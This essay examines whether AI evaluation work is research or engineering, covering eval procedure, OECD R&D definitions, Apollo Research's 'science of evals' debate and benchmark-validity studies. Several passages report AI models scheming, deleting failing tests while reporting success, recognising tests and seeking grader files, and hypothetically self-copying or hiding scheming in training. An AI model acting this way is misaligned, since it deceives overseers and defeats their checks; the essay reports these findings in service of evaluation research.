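# Is AI evaluation work engineering or research, and does the label matter?

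## What evaluators do, and what "research" and "engineering" mean

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a systematic measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers evaluate a model before they release it, businesses before they adopt it, and regulators to find out whether it is safe. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and how they affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. A benchmark is a reusable evaluation, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let people compare systems.

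Evaluators come from machine learning, psychology, security, economics and software engineering, and they disagree about what kind of work they do. Some call for a science of evals that would study evaluation methods and show when to trust their results. Others find that most of the value comes from building and maintaining tasks, environments, graders and infrastructure. The disagreement also matters outside the field, because employers, conferences, universities and tax offices treat research differently from engineering.

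### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model can fix software bugs. Before the team can test this, it has to decide which bugs and programs to use, what tools to give the model, and who judges whether a bug is fixed. It might narrow the question to whether the model, given a real program and a written bug report, can change the code to fix the bug without breaking anything else.

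Someone then has to write tasks, each with defined inputs and a definite standard of success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an invented example in which the model must fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. The task's author should also write a reference solution, a fix that is known to work, to prove that the task is solvable. For a product in early development, 20 to 50 tasks are enough to start with, because each change tends to have a large effect, and smaller effects take more tasks to detect.

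The team also builds a container for the model to work in, a bundle of software meant to behave the same way on any machine. It holds the faulty program, the right version of the programming language and every library the program needs. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy. The setup is fiddly, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. If a library is missing, or the machine runs out of memory halfway through, the results will look as if the model could not fix the bug.

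A grader determines whether an answer counts as correct. It can be a test suite, a rule, a person or another model. For the login bug, two tests cover most of what needs checking. One submits an empty password, the other submits no password, and the system must refuse both. The program's older tests must also still pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark made from bug reports in popular Python projects, is graded the same way. Such tests are fast, repeatable and cheap to run, but Anthropic warns that they are brittle because they can reject a valid solution their author didn't expect. A team that also cares about code quality might add a second grader, a language model with a written rubric, and people then have to check that model's marks against their own.

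A language model by itself only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps, such as reading files, editing them, running the tests and trying again. Anyone who evaluates such an agent is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A clumsy scaffold or a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators put effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to get the model to show the most it can do. They have to judge when to stop, because nobody can prove that no better prompt exists.

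The team then gives the model several trials at each task, because its output varies from one attempt to the next. If the model has a probability *p* of fixing a particular bug, and the trials are independent, then its chance of at least one success in *k* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which evaluators call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*, or pass^k. With *p* = 0.75 and three trials, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%, so the team has to choose which measure to use. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one good solution is enough and pass^k where users expect success every time. If a leading model fails every one of many trials at a task, the task is usually broken and worth checking.

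An evaluation ends with a number and a claim that somebody draws from it. If the model fixed 62% of the bugs on its first try, the claim might be that it can fix most bugs in Python programs, or that a company could give it a junior programmer's work. Burden and colleagues distinguish evaluations that report observations, such as a system's score on a test, from those that model constructs, the underlying abilities that would explain the score. Moving from the observation to the construct takes no code, and it is probably the riskiest step in the procedure. The 62% was measured on these bugs with this scaffold, and it may not hold for a hospital's billing system.

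### Capability and propensity, validity and reliability

The bug test is a capability evaluation. It measures what a model can do, so elicitation matters a great deal. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. The team could reuse its containers for a propensity evaluation by making some of the bugs impossible to fix honestly and counting how often the model deletes the failing test and reports success. Coaxing the model towards a particular result would spoil this measurement. The conditions should resemble ordinary use, because a tendency that appears only under strange prompting is a poor guide to how the model behaves without it.

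Two properties determine how much trust either kind of evaluation deserves. The first is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a model can write a correct script and still fail because it saved the file elsewhere, so the score partly reflects luck in guessing the file path.

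Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. If a model fixes a certain bug half the time, a second team that repeats a single trial will get the opposite result half the time. Running more trials helps with this, but it doesn't help with the script in the wrong folder, which would fail every time and so make the test highly reliable despite the error.

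### Three things people mean by the label

People who argue over whether this work is research or engineering tend to mix up its aim, its novelty, and the occupation of the person doing it.

The first way to distinguish research from engineering is by aim. Research aims at general knowledge, and engineering aims at a working instrument. Burden and colleagues sort evaluators in roughly this way. Researchers want to understand and improve AI systems scientifically, deployers want to know whether a product is fit to sell, and regulators want assurance about safety and legal compliance. The employer is irrelevant, so someone at a private company who evaluates models for the sake of scientific understanding counts as a researcher. By this definition, a team that runs the bug test to pick a model for its product is doing engineering, and a team that runs it to learn what makes a bug hard is doing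 research, even if both use the same code. The distinction is a little awkward in practice because many teams have both aims.

Novelty is a different matter. Did anyone know beforehand how to do the work, and how it would turn out? For this there is an official definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) is a handbook for statisticians who measure spending on research and experimental development (R&D). To count as R&D, an activity has to meet five criteria, all of them, at least in principle:

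- *Novel.* The work aims at new findings. In a business, that means findings new to the firm and not already in use in its industry, which rules out copying and reverse engineering.
- *Creative.* It rests on original ideas that are not obvious. Routine changes to a product are out, but new methods for doing common tasks are in.
- *Uncertain.* At the outset nobody can say precisely what the outcome will be, or how much time and money it will take.
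- *Systematic.* People plan the work, budget for it and keep records of what they did and what came of it.
- *Transferable and/or reproducible.* Other researchers can use the knowledge and repeat the result. A firm may keep its findings secret from outsiders so long as it records them for its own researchers. Failed projects qualify too.

The OECD's definition of R&D excludes routine testing, "even if undertaken by R&D personnel". A special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug is R&D, but blood tests for an ordinary medical check are not. Investigating new ways of measuring temperature also counts, but keeping a daily temperature record does not. Laboratories that check products against standards do R&D when they devise new or substantially improved testing methods, but not when they carry out standard testing and benchmarking. The passage on these laboratories concerns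 public bodies and consumer organisations, not language models, but the distinction applies fairly well to AI evaluation. Running an existing benchmark on the latest model is like recording the daily temperature, while working out how to measure bug fixing in the first place is like developing a new way to measure temperature.

The OECD still presents the 2015 edition as the current manual, but it has since added guidance on software. A February 2025 draft of that guidance, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), covers machine learning directly, and the OECD published the final version that June. Under the draft, whether evaluating a machine learning model counts as R&D depends on whether the R&D part of the project needs the evaluation and on what kind of uncertainty the evaluation resolves. The OECD compares the evaluation stage with phase 3 clinical trials,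 the last large trials before a drug's approval, which statisticians conventionally treat as R&D. The draft also summarises the British tax authority's similar advice on software, under which testing qualifies when the results feed back into development but not when it merely confirms that a finished product works.

The draft applies its criteria to the project as a whole, which matters a lot to evaluators because even routine software qualifies as R&D if an R&D project cannot do without it. The OECD's example is routine code that makes laboratory equipment record the data for an experiment. If the code also serves other purposes, only the R&D share of its cost counts. A container that a team builds to study a new way of measuring programming skill is therefore part of R&D, but an identical container built for a weekly check that the product still works is not.

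These distinctions have financial consequences. Statisticians around the world use the Frascati definition, and the OECD notes that the international rules for national accounts adopted it in 2008, when they began to treat R&D spending as investment. By the OECD's count, 33 of its 38 member jurisdictions gave tax relief on R&D spending in 2025, up from 19 in 2000. Tax authorities adapt the Frascati definition, so work that counts as R&D in the statistics may not qualify for tax relief. Some firms doubt that anyone can separate R&D from other work. In correspondence with the US financial regulator in 2016, which the OECD quotes, Amazon argued that it researches, designs, develops and maintains its products simultaneously, and that any division of the costs would be imprecise. A team that repairs a benchmark's tasks while it studies the scores would have much the same difficulty dividing its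 costs.

The third meaning is occupation, which covers a person's job title, career ladder and credit. Many AI organisations hire research scientists to choose questions and publish, and research engineers to build and run the systems that experiments need. These titles are a poor guide to the other two meanings. In R&D statistics, "researcher" includes anyone in charge of experimental development. The OECD expects software engineers to be among the leading researchers in several industries, while junior programmers and data scientists may count as technicians. Conversely, under the rule on routine tests, a research scientist is not doing R&D while running a standard benchmark.

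### The bug test under each meaning

The table below roughly sorts the steps of the bug test. The aim column is based on whether a step directly produces knowledge or a piece of equipment. The last column shows a common division of labour, which differs between employers.

| Step | Aim | Novelty and uncertainty | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Research | Research, unless the team copies an existing test | Research scientist |
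| Writing tasks | Engineering | Research for the first tasks of a new kind, routine afterwards | Either |
| Building the container | Engineering | Routine, unless a research project depends on it | Research engineer |
| Building the grader | Engineering | Research where good answers take many forms, otherwise routine | Research engineer |
| Elicitation | Engineering | Research, since nobody knows the model's ceiling in advance | Either |
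| Running the trials | Engineering | Routine, unless a research project depends on it | Research engineer |
| Drawing the claim | Research | Research, if it goes beyond the tasks in the test | Research scientist |

The beginning and end of the procedure look like research under every meaning of the word, at least when the test is new. The middle is harder to classify, and the grader is the best example. Its purpose is entirely practical and an engineer usually builds it, but while working on it a team often discovers that it had not quite decided what it was measuring. Anthropic reports a case from τ2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer. To settle whether that should count as a pass, someone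 has to decide whether the benchmark is supposed to measure obedience to a policy or service to a customer, and debugging the grader can't answer that.

The aim column also depends on how much of the work one considers. The container is equipment by itself, but in a study of what makes bugs hard it is used to gain knowledge, and the OECD's rule about whole projects would count it as part of the research. So two people can agree on every fact about who did what in an evaluation and still disagree about whether it was research or engineering.

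Some of the dispute is factual, though, such as whether the lessons of one evaluation help with the next, and whether bad results come more often from poor theory or from broken containers. Four questions help to separate the factual issues from the verbal ones in any particular case. The first is what was uncertain when the work began. This tests for novelty, which laborious work does not necessarily have. The second is what knowledge carried over to other work. What other people went on to use is better evidence of this than what the team hoped for. The third is what people had to build before they could learn anything. The Frascati criteria don't answer this, because they sort work by kind and don't measure how much of each kind a result needs. The fourth is what the label itself changed, in status, publishing, pay or promotion, for work that would have been the same under another name.

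## Apollo Research's call for a science of evals and the replies

Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests AI systems, mainly for signs that they deceive the people in charge of them. In January 2024, while still in its first year, it published a short manifesto titled *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*. The post calls for academics, companies, auditors, funders and lawmakers to coordinate, but does not offer a finished method.

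### Why Apollo wanted a science

Apollo's argument starts from how eval results are used. Several AI developers had adopted responsible scaling policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability in tests. Apollo expected that laws might one day tie risk thresholds to specific evals too. A bad result could then stop a release and cost a company a lot of money, and the company might challenge the decision in court. Apollo thought the evals of the time would not withstand that scrutiny.

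Apollo's main evidence was that scores can change when the model hasn't. It quoted a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, in which subtle changes to prompt format moved the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. It also quoted Anthropic's observation that relabelling multiple-choice options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, can shift a score by about 5 points. The 76 points are a worst case, and 5 points are probably closer to what evaluators usually see. But even 5 points matter when a policy has a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 52%, relabelling the options could decide whether the company may release it.

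The problem is worse for safety evals because they often try to estimate the most a model can do. Apollo's example was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Google had just set a record on it with Gemini Ultra, using a new way of combining several chains of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra when both used a simpler method, a majority vote over 32 answers. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat Google's record with another prompting technique. A better prompt could likewise overturn a finding that a model cannot do something dangerous.

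Apollo concluded that evaluation was still "much more an art than a science", and that even shoes get more systematic testing. It grouped the research it wanted under two questions, which roughly match construct validity and reliability. The first is whether an eval measures the right quantity. A test for violent language might catch only the most obvious examples. The second is how far anyone can trust the result. This includes how much of the range of possible inputs a test covers, how much more a model can do after fine-tuning (further training on examples) than with prompting alone, and whether evaluators could ever state that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use.

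Meeting that last request takes many trials. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure. The formula is old and easy, but getting 30,000 trials that resemble normal use is hard, because a team needs a defensible account of what normal use is and a lot of infrastructure.

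Apollo also suggested reporting how much computation it took to elicit a behaviour, since a better prompt might remain undiscovered. An evaluator could then say that a certain amount of searching with the best known method had failed to elicit the behaviour, without claiming that the model could never produce it.

### Three stages, and the comparison with aviation

Apollo holds that most scientific and engineering fields go through a similar cycle, in which exploratory research develops into standards that industry and law can use. In a nascent field, people try out procedures, define basic terms and agree on few practices. Apollo compares this to the beginning of the twentieth century, when aviators were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably at all. During the maturation phase, the parties agree informally on norms, though not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo dates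 this phase in aviation from about 1920 to 1950, a period that includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everybody knows what follows from a given result. Apollo calls such a field "ready for law" and considers aviation mature from about 1960.

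It placed evals for dangerous capabilities near the start of this cycle, though other kinds of evaluation were further along. Researchers on fairness and bias, for example, had tested systems for years and already produced voluntary standards such as model cards, short public documents describing a model. Apollo Research also had defining basic terms on its own to-do list, and in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, it asked for standard definitions of evaluation, red-teaming (actively hunting for a bad behaviour) and benchmarking.

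In Apollo's three stages, a nascent field is mostly a scientific endeavour, whereas people in a mature field largely apply settled procedures, which the OECD counts as routine testing. The post does not mention it, but if the science of evals succeeded, most evaluators would stop doing research in the OECD's sense, and their work would be more like certifying aircraft parts.

### What readers objected to

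Readers of the post replied at length, and Apollo answered most of them. One reader found it clarifying to replace "eval" with "experiment" throughout. The substitution shows how broad the topic is, since experiments on AI systems are too varied to form a single field. This reader would have preferred a call for a science of capability evaluations, and pointed out that even those cover several different questions: whether a model scheming against its developers could do some harmful task if it tried, whether users could get it to do the task today with the tools they have, and whether they could do so in a few years with better tools if the developer released the model openly. Apollo conceded that it had found the idea hard to scope and that the subcategories were necessary. It kept the broad title because evaluators need some reason to be confident in their results whichever kind of eval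 they run.

I think both are right about different parts of the work. The statistics of repeated trials apply across different kinds of evals, but how much elicitation is enough depends on the kind of eval.

Another reader doubted the evidence from prompt formats, arguing that many of the failures Apollo cited came from prompting alone and that moderate fine-tuning on similar questions would probably remove them. If so, the 76 points reflect a weak technique more than a gap in theory. Apollo was not sure, but replied that prompting results are useful anyway because many users can only prompt a model, and that a rule relating prompting to fine-tuning was exactly the kind of knowledge the field lacked.

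The sharpest disagreement was about upper bounds. A reader noted that aviation mostly needs lower bounds. An airline wants to know that a plane can safely fly a given distance, and nobody needs to know the farthest it could ever fly. Evaluators who want to show that a model is safe need something like that second figure. A single success proves that there is a setup in which the model does the dangerous thing, but no number of failures proves that there isn't one. A critic argued that evaluators could therefore settle for demonstrations. If a model copies itself across the internet in a test, the critic said, that should move policymakers without any theory of upper bounds, so evaluators who lack guarantees should get very good at finding alarming demonstrations quickly.

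Apollo answered that it wanted both, and that better science would improve demonstrations too. It added that people will treat a clean result as evidence of safety, especially when a release depends on it, however carefully an evaluator explains that finding no problem proves nothing. Apollo's side of the exchange seems stronger. A demonstration also has to show something definite, and whether demonstrations do so has been contentious. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute called for more rigorous methods of assessing claims about scheming because they took the risk seriously.

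The critic's better point was that planes are safe largely because engineers know where they will fly, design them for those conditions and keep them out of others. A developer might similarly restrict where an AI system is used and gather strong evidence that it is safe there. But the critic admitted that a handful of variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of what a plane encounters, while a language model's situations vary in a great many ways. Apollo agreed that planes are simpler but thought it worth trying to capture most of the variation.

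The same critic thought that Apollo had paid too much attention to the field's standards and its standing with policymakers, and too little to its body of knowledge. Science aims at prediction, and nobody could reliably predict which tasks a model would manage, when an ability would appear, or which methods would help. Researchers may get surprisingly far by accumulating small successes at prediction, even if they can't answer the questions that regulators care about most. Biologists lack the strict bounds that physicists have because their subject is messier, but governments still act on what they learn about new viruses. On this view, safety engineers' practices are a useful source of ideas, but copying them too closely could lead evaluators to produce standardised numbers before they understand what they are measuring.

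Apollo protested that the post would have done net harm if readers took it as a demand for standardised numbers. It wanted understanding first, then predictions, then standards built on them. The post's list of what a mature field should know does include how well evals of current systems predict future ones, but only as the last item. These critics complained that Apollo's proposed science looked too much like an engineering standard, and none of them defended evaluation as engineering.

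### The wheel that already existed

People who had studied AI evaluation for longer responded differently. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), an issue of a monthly newsletter, applauded Apollo's initiative and supported its overall message, but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". One of the newsletter's contributors is José Hernández-Orallo, who works at Valencia and Cambridge. He also co-wrote the *2023 November "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Schellaert, Orallo and colleagues, 2023), which pointed readers to a paper on using psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, to evaluate general-purpose AI.

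Apollo cited the fairness researchers and suggested learning from physicists, who sometimes demand a result five standard deviations from chance before they claim a discovery. Still, the post presents its two main questions largely as open, though psychometricians have studied them for about a century. A year later Burden and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, described a general problem in which groups of evaluators develop in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook one another's contributions. If they are right, part of what the field needs is for someone to read the work of other groups and adapt it, which requires neither new research nor more building.

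### Conceptual work and execution

In the same month as its call for a science, Apollo published a starter guide for people who wanted to work on evals. It later described both pieces as field building, but they give rather different impressions of the work. According to the guide, most projects alternate between a conceptual part and execution. The conceptual part is deciding what property to measure, how best to measure it, and which experiments would give strong evidence. Execution is coding the experiments, running them on different models, analysing the results and writing them up.

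The guide says that many questions at this early stage were conceptually simple, and that most of the progress on them came from doing fairly simple tasks quickly. It advises beginners to pick an interesting quantity, play with a model until they find a crude way to measure it, and then formalise and refine the test. It also cautions that the most important evidence for safety might come from a few well-designed experiments, each of which could take weeks or months of thought beforehand.

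This seems to conflict with the three-stage account, in which a nascent field is mostly science. The two accounts agree if "science" there refers to novelty. Nobody knew how the early experiments would turn out, so they were research by the OECD's test of uncertainty, even though the people running them spent most of their time coding. The guide predicts that evaluators will specialise as the field matures and the easy questions run out, but it recommends against specialising entirely in conceptual work at any stage.

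Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, draws a different lesson from how easy it is to start building evals. Ngo regards this work as scientific research and therefore expects the quality of evals to be heavy-tailed, with a few worth far more than all the rest. People may miss this because almost anyone can start an eval. Ngo offered these views as worries rather than firm conclusions, and gave four criteria for a good eval: it should allow rigorous measurement, show progress across a wide range of ability, test a clearly worrying capability, and lead to some useful response. Ngo often saw proposals that failed all four. For rigour, Ngo advises keeping an eval as simple as possible, because each arbitrary choice gives its designer another chance to reach a preferred result.

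The starter guide is sound advice for someone learning to do evals, but Ngo's view matters more for a funder choosing between projects. If eval quality is heavy-tailed, the number of evals a field produces is a poor measure of its progress, and most of the value lies in the rare good ideas that the guide treats as a caution. Neither Apollo nor Ngo gives data on this. Ngo also grants that a good idea can be very hard to implement well.

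Practical advice from people who make benchmarks tends to mix engineering and research. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, raises the engineering concern that grading must be extremely accurate, because researchers who disagree with how an eval marked their model will quickly dismiss the eval. Wei also says that models must not reach the top of the scale too soon, as happened with the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, which people then stopped using. Avoiding this requires a forecast of what models will be able to do, which careful coding won't provide.

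The *Conclusion* to the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement is firmer, calling evaluation "a measurement problem, not merely an engineering one", because a score is a claim about a construct. That wording still allows evaluation to be partly engineering. *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, a talk for people who test AI products, proposes a third label, data science, for the testing harness. It lists duties such as reading outputs for patterns, designing metrics, and checking automatic graders against human judgement, most of which would also fit Apollo's science of evals.

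### What Apollo did next

In January 2024 Apollo warned that evals were not ready to support decisions such as whether to deploy a model. By 2025 it was testing unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, looking for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals. It advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The released version schemed about half as often as the early version when the prompt gave it no goal and no encouragement, but showed no significant change when the prompt pushed a goal strongly. Apollo wrote in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that it was still uncertain whether its advice had been adequate or overly cautious.

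Apollo's efforts at prediction had mixed results. It had built "precursor" evals, which test simpler abilities that a scheming model would seem to need. According to a research note listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, these had limited power to predict how models did on Apollo's later scheming evals. In *an opinionated evals reading list*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, called one paper the most exciting in the "science of evals". The paper reduces models' benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities and uses them to predict the scores of larger models in the same family. The list also mentions a newer method for estimating how likely an agent is to succeed at a task, but its estimates were poorly calibrated when Apollo helped test it.

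Meanwhile models had begun to recognise when they were being tested. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024), a parallel call for a science, had opened with a warning about a similar problem in cars. Volkswagen's engines switched to a cleaner mode in the laboratory, then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed the awareness and fell when they added it. More trials would not fix this, because they would only measure the behaviour of test-aware models more precisely.

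Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026), whose title adapts that of its earlier call for a science of evals, asks what causes scheming and whether it follows scaling laws, simple formulas that predict a property of a model from its size or its training. Apollo planned to measure how far models try to please whatever is grading them, to train small experimental models in which this tendency grows, and to find out which of the causes get stronger with scale. This plan is much closer to the science of prediction that the critic of 2024 wanted. Apollo expected the work to range from deep conceptual thinking to difficult engineering, and invited both engineers and researchers to apply.

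Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) moved evals down to the organisation's "second priority", because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Evals were still useful for suggesting hypotheses and for separating general patterns from the quirks of one model. Others had by then taken up parts of the 2024 programme. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a statistical framework for checking automatic graders, under the heading *Science of Evaluations*.

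Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that testing a finished model will be insufficient to detect scheming, because a capable model could by then hide it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to also examine earlier versions of the model, the training data, and the developer's decisions during training. It admits that nobody yet knows how to do this properly. Evaluators cannot develop the methods without seeing real training runs, and developers have little reason to show their most valuable secrets to evaluators who have no methods. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, where a leak would do less damage, or with only the data that separates two neighbouring versions of a model.

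## The academic case for an evaluation science

In 2025 researchers at universities and AI companies made a fuller case for a science of evaluation, drawing on fields that Apollo had mostly passed over. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, and results that generalise beyond the conditions of the test. Its researchers also refine their instruments over time and learn something new as they do. They argue that most AI evaluation falls short of this because its usual product is a static benchmark, built quickly and expected to be obsolete within months.

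### Lessons from cars, drugs and thermometers

Weidinger and colleagues look for lessons in industries that already test their products thoroughly. The first is that tests should track what happens in real use. Companies test a drug in stages before approval, but some side effects appear only once many people take it, so doctors, patients and manufacturers keep reporting them after approval. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Similarly, an AI developer might learn from monitoring that users often misunderstand a model's code even when it works, and add a legibility test to its benchmark.

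The second lesson is to keep revising what is measured. The car industry at first blamed crashes on drivers. Later it began to measure "crashworthiness", and in Europe the term came to cover the safety of pedestrians and cyclists too. Similarly, early thermometers gave different readings, so their makers looked for a liquid that behaved reliably, and calibrating them taught people more about temperature.

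The third lesson is that institutions need funding. In 2022, running HELM, Stanford's large suite of benchmarks, once on 30 models required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

Most of these models come from engineering, and the paper acknowledges its debt to systems safety engineering in particular. A crash test is meant to show whether a car is fit for the road, and drivers get most of their protection from routine tests of new cars, which the OECD would not count as research. "Science" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what Weidinger and colleagues want, which also includes monitoring, standards and public money. They ask the field to move towards "use-inspired basic research", which seeks general understanding of a practical problem. Because such work aims at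 both understanding and use, its aim can't determine whether it is research or engineering. A better test may be whether it produces general knowledge. Thermometer makers gained such knowledge when they compared instruments and asked why the readings differed, and they would not have gained it if each had only repaired his own.

### The engineering tradition that already exists

Burden and colleagues found one community that works much like the safety engineers. They sorted the papers in their survey into six paradigms by goals, methods and culture, and some papers belong to more than one.

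| Paradigm | What evaluators typically do | Main purpose | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Run standard tasks and average the scores | Comparing systems | 72 (57%) |
| Exploratory | Design tasks to test a hypothesis about a system's behaviour | Understanding | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | Infer underlying abilities from patterns of answers | Understanding | 15 (12%) |
| Evals | Hunt for unsafe behaviour, often by red-teaming | Assurance and understanding | 13 (10%) |
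| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Look for the worst case and try to put a bound on it | Assurance | 10 (7.9%) |
| Real-world impact | Run trials with people who use the system | Comparing systems, or people with and without AI | 4 (3.2%) |

Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, so their counts are only a rough guide to the field. They also use "evals" more narrowly than others do, mainly to mean safety tests.

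TEVV draws on formal software verification and is common in work on self-driving cars. Its practitioners often define the property they want to measure in formal terms before they test anything, and at best they can guarantee a minimum level of performance. That guarantee requires a detailed understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for large language models. Still, TEVV is the strictest tradition in the survey, and it is an engineering one. Most of the complaints about vague concepts are about benchmarking, which is mainly the work of researchers.

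### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have their own literature on the problem of vague concepts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. "Reasoning" and "safety" are similar, because people disagree about what they mean and there is no true value to check a score against.

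Their framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things. The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as annotation guidelines, a classifier or a scoring rule, and the measurements are the numbers themselves. They say AI evaluators tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument.

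Their paper uses one safety example throughout. Suppose a team wants to measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every kind of insult, so the team narrows it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then reads the research on demeaning language and picks out patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. It decides to count how often each pattern occurs in an output and add up the counts. People can now debate the team's definition of the concept before anyone writes code.

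Next the team builds the instrument. It chooses annotators, who might be linguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers. It writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, runs a pilot, and writes a procedure for adding up the counts. It draws a sample of the chatbot's outputs, and the annotators produce the measurements.

Then the team has to check them. Disabled readers might object that the list omits the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". An audit of the code might find a bug that drops one of the counts from the total. Both faults would make the chatbot look kinder than it is, but a programmer can find only the bug, because the omission is a fault in the definition. The people best placed to notice the omission may be unable to read the code. Wallach and colleagues separate definition from instrument partly so that such people can take part.

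Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, lack the second level. Both define stereotypes only broadly, so the crowdworkers who helped make the tests had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

Wallach and colleagues also answer objections they have heard in conversation. One is that evaluation isn't social science, and they reply that generative AI does subjective, human tasks and is deeply entangled with society. This reply is convincing for demeaning text but less so for the bug test, where "the program's tests pass" is already close to observable. But the bug test needs a systematised concept once somebody claims that the model can do a junior programmer's job.

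They reply "Correct" to people who say the change would be a lot of work, then cite a precedent from engineering. IBM's System/360 computers of 1964 separated the machine's logical structure from its physical construction, and separating definition from instrument is the same kind of step. A software engineer would probably recognise this as writing the specification before the program.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

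*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often benchmark makers do any of this. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They answered the same questions about each article's concept, tasks, scoring and claims.

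Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure appeared in 53.4% of the articles. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Some of the faults are easy to miss, and they can be present even when every question and answer in a benchmark is correct. One example is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them therefore won't predict how it does with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

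Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that, sample tasks representatively, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. A careful builder would follow several of these anyway, for example by checking the quality of every task and keeping a hidden set of questions. Members of the team report in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, that one academic reviewer called the advice "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

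The review's percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. When two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from Bean and colleagues' work that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. That goes too far, because a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never showed that it is. Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found that it had no error analysis and had probably leaked into training data, but still judged it generally valid for school mathematics. They had doubts about whether success on it also shows "logical reasoning".

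### What statistics adds

Statistics deals with a narrower problem, which is how far a score could have moved by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The model's score on the whole pool will lie within about two standard errors of the measured score 95% of the time.

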